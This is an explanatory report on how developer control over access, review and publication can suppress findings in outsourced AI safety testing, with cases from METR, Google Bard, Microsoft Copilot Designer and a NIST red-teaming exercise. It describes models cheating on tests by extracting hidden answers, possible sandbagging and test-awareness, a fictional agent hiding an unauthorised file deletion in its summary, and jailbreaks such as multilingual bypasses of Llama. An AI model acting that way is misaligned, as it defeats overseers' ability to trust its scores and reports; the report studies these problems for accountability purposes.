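# Independence and honest reporting in outsourced AI safety testing

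## Who tests AI systems for their developers, and where a finding can be lost

A safety test of an AI model, called an evaluation, is a structured attempt to find out what the model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or examine a company's own safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Companies use the results to make decisions. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, the company may make it decline hacking requests from the general public or postpone its release.

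An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer (the company that builds the model) that tests the developer's systems or examines its safety practices. Almost every evaluator needs something from the developer before starting work, whether a copy of an unreleased model, internal documents, computing power or a fee. The people best placed to notice a problem therefore tend to depend on the company it would embarrass. Employees who report their results through a supervisor are in a similar position. An adverse finding is a result that is worse for the developer, or less welcome to a supervisor, than they expected.

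Many current tests evaluate agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps using tools such as a command line. Each attempt at a task is called a run. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, had OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 tasks. It then fitted a curve relating the model's success to how long each task takes people, and used the curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length, about 2 hours 42 minutes, is the model's "time horizon".

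Scores like this depend on how the test is set up. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raised an agent's budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Anyone who dislikes a result can therefore question some choice in the set-up, and sometimes the objection will be right.

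### The testers and what they depend on

Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, in-house teams first assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders check that work, apply their own methods, or lend expertise that the company lacks. In-house testers know the system best, but the developer pays their salaries and decides who reads their results.

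Individual contractors are often subject experts or "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weak points. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biology scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and scored the help they got. OpenAI then reported the exercise in its system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models. A contractor in that position supplies observations for someone else to write up, and the client keeps editorial control, the power to decide a report's conclusions and wording.

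Evaluation organisations run whole studies of their own and are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations but has accepted access and tokens from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that free computing power and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that could bias a tester's judgement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives further examples: reliance on regular contracts from one developer, shares in the company, and the prospect of a job there.

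The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that several evaluators have adopted, an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

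A promise that testers' pay won't depend on their results is useful, but it doesn't cover whom the developer invites next time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Drawing on earlier work by Whittaker, the paper describes how researchers who rely on industry resources come under pressure to avoid findings that might lose them their access, even when nobody censors them. This pressure is very hard to document because nobody has to make a threat.

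Government institutes have public money but still depend on developers for access to models. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a scheme in which developers could volunteer for testing and choose whether the US institute saw the results. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious requests it tried, which OpenAI had supplied. The published result was clearly unfavourable to OpenAI, so an institute that depends on a developer can still report adverse findings, but that dependence helped decide what the institute tested. Adan and colleagues found that in the international network's joint exercises, the lead institutes ran the models, while Kenya's institute built tasks and tools but had no documented run of its own. An institute in that position may be unable to repeat a result it doubts.

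Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the developer controls the terms whether it only gives evaluators access or commissions and pays them. The same question of control arises with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026.

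### From observation to print

Several decisions lie between a model's odd behaviour and a reader outside the company, and people other than the tester make most of them.

A finding can first be lost through the test's scope, meaning the agreed limits on which systems, dates, questions and records it covers. A problem outside those limits goes unnoticed, or someone notices it and rules it off topic. The limits can also tighten during the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that both sides settle access rights before work begins, because a developer could otherwise restrict access during the review or keep evaluators from following up on something worrying.

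The tester then has to record the observation, which depends on what they could see. If an agent conceals an action from its user, its final answer may look ordinary. The evidence is in the log of its tool use, or in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. OpenAI has given several evaluators access to the chain of thought, but a tester without that access may have nothing to record. Notes can also be lost, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that excessive developer control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the independence of the assessment.

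The tester's supervisor reads the result next and decides whether it is a real finding or a glitch. The supervisor might call the runs faulty, or average them with others so that nobody notices them. This decision may take only a sentence in a meeting, so a finding can be lost at this stage without a trace.

Findings can be lost when they are summarised in the report to the client. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deception in models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would "sandbag" (underperform on purpose) when it understood that a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. Apollo reported both facts. A one-line summary would have left out the signs that the model recognised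 the test, which are a reason to treat its reassuring score with caution.

The client then reviews the draft. Outside testers usually work under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that bars them from revealing what they learned without consent. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI has published, the tester must submit research publications for review and written approval, and "confidential information" includes the outputs of unreleased models and the tester's own work product from them. For a test before release, that covers nearly everything the tester has. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2026), in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described a similar informal understanding and said it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested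 on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's review was therefore less restrictive than the contract allowed, and OpenAI could have made it stricter without changing the contract.

The last stage at which a finding can be lost is publication. The full report may never be published, or it may be reduced to a sentence in a system card. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what such reports include or leave out. Some evaluators publish their own reports. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives the dates of its access, 2 to 9 April 2026, and notes that the filter on biological content was off. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' own reports with STREAM, a checklist of what they should disclose about their tests. It argues that more detail would let more experts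 find the weak points.

### Correction and suppression

Some findings should be discarded because the test was flawed. OpenAI considers broken tests common enough to count as a standard risk, and lists causes such as missing files, wrong answer keys and unreliable tools. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication, in which outside assessors rerun a developer's test, often turns up errors in the original and is aimed mostly at results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI complained in a July 2025 report that many tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly does what people do not want, rely on anecdote and lack control conditions. A supervisor can therefore reasonably doubt a finding that an agent hid something.

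Some true findings include details that should not be published, such as a recipe for a pathogen, an unpatched security hole, a user's private messages or a trade secret. Redaction is the removal of specific information from a report before publication, usually at the developer's request. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information in its drafts, but does not let them redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio does redact, it indicates whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions. This note, called a redaction statement, lets readers know that something is missing without revealing what it is.

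An honest deletion of test data looks the same as a dishonest one, so readers have to judge it by what the testers report with it: a written reason, a rerun, the original result, and any dissent. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example. METR staff reviewed failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Removing those tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR published both figures, gave its reasons, and acknowledged that the procedure was "highly biased" because it had looked for defects only among the failures.

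How METR counted cheating runs mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 when it discarded them, and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. It published all three estimates and called none of them robust. In a similar case, METR's test of GPT-5.4, human review of cheating runs cut the estimate from roughly 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI concluded from that case that readers should see which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. This rule is sound, and it should apply equally when the disqualified runs are embarrassing.

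Kalkar and colleagues propose making these habits formal procedure. Evaluators would record a plan before testing begins, then document and justify every later change. Their reports would separate the planned tests from later exploration, and unresolved disputes with the company would stay visible in the record.

### An invented example: six runs in 200

In a fictional case, a contractor runs an agent 200 times on an office task and reads the logs. In 6 runs, the agent deletes a file it had no permission to touch and omits the deletion from its closing summary. The supervisor had expected no such runs.

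Reported in full, the rate is 6/200, or 3%, and a 95% interval for the true rate goes from about 1.4% to 6.4% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). If the supervisor decides that the six runs were faulty and drops them, the reported result becomes 0 of 194. When an event never occurs in *n* runs, a one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, here about 1.5%. So instead of learning that the agent probably conceals deletions at least 1.4% of the time, readers are told that nobody has seen it do so and that the rate is probably below 1.5%. This second bound is worthless if the supervisor picked the runs by their outcome, because that method yields zero whatever the true rate is.

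The supervisor could still be right, since the logging software may have lost the line in which the agent reported the deletion. In that case, lines should also be missing from some of the other 194 runs, and an honest exclusion would require the same check on all 200. A rerun would provide more evidence. Suppose the contractor repairs the fault and runs the agent 200 more times. The chance of seeing no cases would be only about 0.2% at a true rate of 3% (0.97 to the power 200), and about 6% at a true rate of 1.4%. A rerun with no cases would therefore be strong support for the supervisor, though not proof, and only if the repair left the task itself unchanged.

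An outside reader could detect and judge the exclusion from a record with these entries:

- the plan, dated before the first run, with the number of runs (200) and the rule for discarding one
- the number of runs started, finished and scored, so that 200 and 194 stand side by side
- for each of the six runs, its number, the reason for dropping it, who decided, and whether that person already knew the outcome
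- the result both ways, 6 of 200 and 0 of 194
- the outcome of the rerun, and the contractor's objection if the contractor still disagrees

Without such a record, an attentive reader of "0 of 194" might still wonder about the odd total. The supervisor can remove even that clue by having the contractor run the agent six more times and reporting 0 of 200. Only the raw log would then show the substitution, because its run numbers would go up to 206 with six missing, and the contractor's non-disclosure agreement may well cover the log.

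## Findings that were overruled or never published: Google Bard, Microsoft Copilot Designer and a US government exercise

Outsiders usually learn that an organisation softened or shelved a finding only when someone who saw it talks to a reporter or writes an open letter, so few cases are documented. Three cases from 2023 and 2024 are documented well enough to examine. Google and Microsoft have since changed the products, and the US government has changed administrations. But in all three cases, the people who found the problem had to rely on a manager, an employer or a government sponsor to pass it on or act on it.

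### Google Bard: a risk evaluation that changed on its way up

Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Shortly before the release, Google asked ordinary employees to try it. Two staff reviewers also wrote a pre-release risk evaluation for the Responsible Innovation group, a team under Jen Gennai that checked products against the company's AI principles.

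Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots of an internal discussion in which one tester called Bard "a pathological liar", according to their article *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which ran in Insurance Journal. One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. The two reviewers also thought the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its release, according to Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), which summarised a New York Times report.

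In February one employee wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group, where nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. The reviewers' evaluation went to Gennai, and accounts differ on what she did with it. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that she altered the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Bloomberg's sources, also unnamed, said that she overruled the evaluation. The difference matters because a manager who overrules an evaluation can still send it to executives intact with her disagreement attached, but if she rewrites it, they may never learn that the reviewers objected.

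Gennai said on the record that she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed it to senior product, research and business executives. By her account, they approved a limited, experimental release with stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. Google told Business Insider that people widely recognised the release as cautious and limited. In a later description of Bard, Google again called the launch an experiment and said it had developed the product in accordance with its AI principles.

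Gennai and the Times's sources therefore agree that the analysis changed between the reviewers and the executives. They contradict each other about the risks, which she says she added to and the sources say she played down. Both accounts could be true about the recommendation, because she could have added risks and also removed the advice not to launch. She doesn't say, in the remarks that Business Insider and Bloomberg quote, whether that advice was still there when the executives read the document. Comparing the two versions would settle the question, but the press reports don't reproduce either one.

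Gennai's rule about the reviewers' role has some merit. A company can reasonably ask one group to describe the risks and another to decide whether to accept them, and the second group may know about safeguards that the first has not seen. But an executive who reads "Do not launch" learns that the reviewers consider the risks too great for the safeguards, which a list of risks would not show, however long it was. If the reviewers had exceeded their role, Gennai could have forwarded their advice with a note saying so.

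The standard for release had also changed before the reviewers wrote anything. In December 2022 Google's leadership declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories. She said child safety would still need 100%, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Lowering a pass mark is a policy decision, and the staff in the meeting at least knew about it, but it makes a bad result less likely to delay a launch even if nobody alters the report. Current and former workers told Bloomberg that safety staff had been instructed not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. This may be a resentful description of Gennai's rule about reviewers. Two employees added that ethics review was voluntary for most products,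 so Google may not have broken its own rules.

One former Google researcher, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, spoke under his own name about a milder form of pressure. He had co-authored a paper arguing that large foundation models cannot be both robust and private. He said that Google questioned his taking part under its name, and that he dropped the affiliation rather than defend the work through an internal process. The paper came out without Google's name on it. Some employees, however, told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

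The claim that Gennai removed the recommendation rests entirely on anonymous sources. An unnamed former high-level employee repeated it in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google replied that the claims were old, came from a single former employee and gave an inaccurate picture of how it launches products. The same people may have spoken to more than one of the three outlets, so their accounts shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. The Fox Business source also said that many reviewers at Google had no technical background and that the company assigned reviews through a web form with no deadlines. If so, a director could have had honest reasons to correct a weak review, but those reasons would not explain removing its conclusion without saying so.

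According to the same source, Google has since disbanded the Responsible Innovation group and moved its work to compliance and trust-and-safety teams, and the focus of risk assessment has shifted from harm to users towards risk to the business. Google's public reporting has been uneven. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and would not say whether it had given the model to US or UK government evaluators. Google later published a six-page model card (a developer's summary of a model and its tests). Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, found its safety information "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report. Even a full model card would probably not show outsiders whether an internal reviewer had advised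 against the launch.

### Microsoft Copilot Designer: pressure on the person who reported

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, and sources disagree about whether testing was part of his job. Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*, drawing on CNBC, says he tested the company's image generator in his free time. GZERO Media describes him as a red-teamer assigned to test it. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), in an Associated Press report, says only that his job involved AI products for retail customers. Thurrott's version fits better with the three months Jones then spent looking for someone to read his findings, because an assigned tester would normally have had a report to write and someone waiting to read it.

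He said he had found a vulnerability in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, that let users bypass its guardrails and make violent and explicit images. He also said that Copilot Designer, the Microsoft tool derived from DALL-E 3, produced harmful pictures even from innocent prompts. His example was the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced an image of a sexually objectified woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He also listed violence, underage drinking, drug use and misuse of trademarks. According to CNN, he criticised Microsoft for marketing the tool as safe for children despite known risks. The passages that reporters quoted don't include how often any of this happened, but the tool was public, so anybody could try the prompts.

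GeekWire and O'Brien document the order in which he reported them:

- **1 December 2023:** Jones told his leadership team about the DALL-E 3 vulnerability, and they sent him to an internal security system, Report It Now. Later that day he received a reply that the system monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that his report didn't seem to affect either, and that the case was closed. It suggested OpenAI's website.
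- **9 December:** He submitted the details to OpenAI through its website. He says he got no response.
- **14 December:** He posted a letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's nonprofit board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and told his leadership team. His manager soon informed him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it at once and would explain afterwards. He deleted it.
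- **30 January 2024:** Days after explicit fake images of Taylor Swift had spread online, he wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general.
- **6 March:** He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to take Copilot Designer off the market until it was safer.

Microsoft replied to the January letter that it had investigated and that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI said the same of its own systems. Both may have been right, since none of the press reports describes an independent test of the technique. But their denials concern the DALL-E 3 vulnerability and don't address the complaint about Copilot Designer that he took to the FTC in March. That complaint involved ordinary prompts such as "car accident", where a sexualised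 image would mean the filters had failed even though the user wasn't trying to bypass them.

Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could check his concerns before he made them public. Jones replied by sharing the text of the message that had closed his case. He added that by five o'clock on the day he sent the January letter, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns. Microsoft then updated its statement to say that his report concerned an OpenAI product and that a senior Microsoft product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI.

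The quick closure may have been an honest mistake. The staff behind Report It Now looked for intruders, so a report about a model drawing offensive images fell outside the system's scope. But referring Jones to OpenAI could solve only part of the problem. He told the Associated Press that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful images, because the two companies had put different safeguards over the same model. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without OpenAI.

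Microsoft may also have had a legitimate reason to want the LinkedIn letter removed. Security researchers commonly give a company weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publicise it, and Jones had waited five days after writing to OpenAI. But an appeal to withdraw a product need not reveal how to attack it, and Jones says the legal department never gave him the explanation he was promised, though he asked repeatedly for a month. The evidence that Microsoft demanded the removal is his own signed account of what his manager told him. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the demand in the statements that GeekWire and the Associated Press printed. None of this depends on anonymous sources, so it is easier to assess than the Bard case.

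Jones told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if necessary, though the legal protection available to such employees varies. He asked the government to set up a system that company staff could use to report AI risks without fear of retaliation. This would be a protected reporting channel, meaning that law or binding policy forbids retaliation against people who use it.

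The FTC confirmed only that it had received Jones's letter. Microsoft changed the product within two days. By 8 March, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Copilot Designer was blocking prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" and refusing to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles. Violent car-crash scenes and copyright problems remained. In a remark quoted by GZERO Media, Microsoft attributed the changes to continuous monitoring and adjustment and did not credit Jones. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although Microsoft had already strengthened the tool's safeguards against pornographic deepfakes earlier in the year. Microsoft did not withdraw the tool. Jones had repeatedly urged it to do so and it had refused, according to his letter to the FTC, which is quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who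 raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. In its quoted statements, Microsoft mentions no change to how it handles reports like his.

### The Arlington exercise: a finished report that NIST did not release

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes measurement standards and voluntary guidance for industry. In 2024 it was piloting ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that combined ordinary model tests, red teaming and user trials. NIST worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI. In August, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that the two were recruiting people to find flaws in AI office software, and that anyone in the United States could enter the first round.

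*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a short conference paper by the organisers, reports that 457 people enrolled in the online round and attacked three language models in deliberately mundane scenarios. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The 30 highest scorers won places at an in-person exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED, puts the number of researchers there at about 40, which may include people who had not come through the online round.

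Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked. According to The Decoder, the targets were Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, a firm now owned by Cisco. The testers, working in two teams, had to make the systems misbehave in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, was useful for organising such attacks.

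In two days the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks. They also found that some of the categories in the guide from NIST, which sponsored the exercise, were too vague to use in practice.

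The number 139 is hard to interpret by itself. It comes to three or four successes per tester, but nobody can calculate how often an attack worked without the number of failed attempts. The press account also doesn't divide the total among the four systems or separate trivial lapses from serious ones. A full report might have included these details. The testers were the best attackers from a field of hundreds, so their results are better evidence of what a determined person could do than of what an ordinary user would experience.

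Company representatives attended the exercise, so some of the people who most needed the findings heard them immediately. One tester, who has a humanities doctorate and blogs on a Williams College site, recalled in *Red Teaming 2* talking to engineers from Meta and Microsoft and to officials from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office. The participants then wrote a report on their vulnerabilities and exploits, but NIST did not release it. The same tester confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), adding that "it was January 2025… draw your own conclusions."

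Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president that month. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work touching on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST staff member, also unnamed, said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to past political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment, according to The Decoder.

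The evidence that NIST didn't release the report is much stronger than the evidence about why. A participant says on a personal site that it wasn't released, and the agencies didn't deny this when they had the chance. The explanations all come from unnamed people and don't fully agree. The Decoder's headline refers to political pressure, but the sources in its article describe something closer to officials avoiding trouble they expected. Nobody in that account mentions an order from the new administration. If the former staff member is right about the Biden years, the change of president can't be the whole explanation.

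NIST might have had an acceptable reason to withhold some of the findings, since a list of 139 working attacks would help attackers and Meta cannot repair copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. But NIST could still have published a version without the attack instructions, and none of the sources gave security as the reason. Withholding the criticism of the guide is harder to justify. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red teaming and for revisions to NIST's framework, including the removal of terms such as "misinformation". Officials revising the framework could have used a list of categories that testers had found unworkable.

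WIRED published its story in August 2025. The organisers' paper, which appeared that October, still contained no count of successful attacks and named none of the four companies. Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as their partner for the online round and thank colleagues there, but attribute the Arlington event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They are much more open about an exercise across nine countries and languages that Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024 with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. They name the authority as the sponsor, and one of its staff co-wrote the paper.

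NIST has published related work since. In November 2025 it released a report on the ARIA pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The Arlington exercise involved four companies, so the report appears to cover a different evaluation rather than being the missing Arlington report. In September 2026 NIST added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation now writes in the *CAISI Research Blog* about red-teaming competitions and models that cheat on tests. NIST is evidently willing to publish on the subject, which makes its silence about the Arlington report more conspicuous.

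### Rewriting, pressure and non-publication compared

The three mechanisms keep information from different people. If the Times's sources are right, the rewriting at Google meant that the executives deciding whether to launch Bard may have approved it without knowing that its reviewers had advised against it. Microsoft's managers knew what Jones thought, but the public lost access to his letter for nearly seven weeks, until he wrote to the politicians. In Arlington, the companies could start repairs straight away, but their customers, other developers with similar models and the users of NIST's guide had to wait ten months for a press summary.

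Rewriting findings is also the hardest of these practices to detect, because readers receive a document that looks complete and have no reason to ask for another. Pressure on someone who reports a problem leaves at least one witness, often an aggrieved one who has kept dates and messages. When the results of a public exercise go unpublished, dozens of participants can tell that the report is missing. The cases that reach the press therefore probably underrepresent rewriting, and nobody can use them to estimate how common any of these practices is. That requires studies that compare original results with published ones, as researchers have done for pollution audits and drug trials.

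A safeguard against one way of suppressing findings may not prevent another. Google's executives would have known about the reviewers' objection if the rules had required Gennai to attach the original evaluation to her own version. That rule would not have helped the Arlington testers, because the sponsor alone could decide whether to release their finished report. They needed a publication date and redaction terms agreed before testing began. Neither measure would have applied to Jones, who had no commission and no report. He needed someone at Microsoft to be responsible for harmful outputs from a partner's model, and he needed a written reason when the company told him to take his letter down.

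## How METR's publication terms with developers changed, 2023 to May 2026

METR has worked with AI developers under a series of agreements since 2023, and its recent reports usually explain what the developer could review or withhold. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on individual models, dated March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download, so METR could test them and publish without asking the developers. METR had to accept OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms to test their unreleased models.

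### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. In early 2023 OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 as part of a wider red-teaming effort, and Anthropic gave it access to Claude. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of a particular task). It also never tested the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. One of ARC's main questions was whether the model could seek power, and both improvements mattered because the earlier versions had been too limited to seek power well.

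OpenAI disclosed these gaps in GPT-4's system card and said that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risks.

METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR's list includes a public report on GPT-4 and Claude, dated 17 March 2023, but METR had no right to publish one over the companies' objections. If it had found something alarming and a company had disagreed, METR could have argued only with that company.

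Some people took METR for an auditor, but METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The mistake is understandable, because a system card that names an outside tester reassures readers, and few will ask whether the tester was free to contradict the card.

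The pilots also gave METR no right to test later models. The next partnership METR lists, with OpenAI on GPT-4o, dates from August 2024, almost 17 months later.

### GPT-5 and the list of assumptions

METR had much better access by the time it published its report on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI let it read the model's chain of thought, which METR searched with an automated monitor for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR also used its own methods and chose which threats to examine.

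OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and METR disclosed this in a note on independence. Lucas Sato of METR later said in an online discussion that METR had redacted some details and specific wording about OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that the redactions did not affect the conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

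Sato's assurance is only a METR employee's word, but the list lets readers consider what they might have lost with each cut. The extracts from the model's reasoning were probably the most useful of the three. With longer extracts, other researchers could have judged for themselves whether the model was holding back. OpenAI may also have had a good reason to protect the reasoning, since competitors can use it to train their own models.

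The questionnaire was METR's "assurance checklist", and it covered facts that no outside test could establish. For example, a model that fails a difficult programming task may be unable to do it, but the developer may also have trained it to hide the ability, or may know of a tool that would have let it succeed. METR therefore wrote down the factual assumptions behind its conclusions and asked OpenAI to confirm or correct them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results were not misleading.

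The method is easier to see in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which followed in November 2025 and includes a summary of OpenAI's answers. Among other things, OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results
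- it had told METR about any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically

METR had not verified these statements but assumed for its assessment that they were true. Its conclusion that the risk was low therefore depended partly on the word of OpenAI, whose model it was testing. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know what to doubt. If OpenAI had been wrong about the training pressure, for example, METR's search of the model's reasoning would have been weaker evidence.

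METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It extrapolated from past progress and got a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, but based its argument on a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours. OpenAI gave METR information related to the assumptions behind that ceiling. The information stayed confidential, but METR wrote that it believed the ceiling was justified.

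Readers can't check this statement, and the terms of publication make it harder to interpret. OpenAI had the same legal right to block conclusions that it later had over the GPT-5.6 Sol report. If the confidential information had undermined the ceiling, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to say so. The statement still has some value because METR could have dropped the ceiling or declined to publish, but METR was freer to report good news from the confidential material than bad news.

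The schedule also limited what METR could check. METR received a first version of the model on 4 November and sent OpenAI the checklist the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November it warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, so it had very little time to investigate anything odd in the results before the company's review began.

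### Anthropic's sabotage report and its redactions

In August 2025 METR started a different kind of project with Anthropic, which was writing a report to argue that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic chose the claims and assembled the evidence, and METR criticised the result. METR distinguishes this from an independent assessment, in which the evaluator builds its own case for danger or safety. The difference matters because a critic can usually find a weak step in an argument more easily than a danger the argument omits.

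Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report and the version it planned to publish. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied a draft critique by its internal stress-testing team, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR could ask Anthropic staff further questions in writing and on calls.

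Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions and to address four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for removing it
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any cut was material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts small. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact. METR agreed that the removed details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

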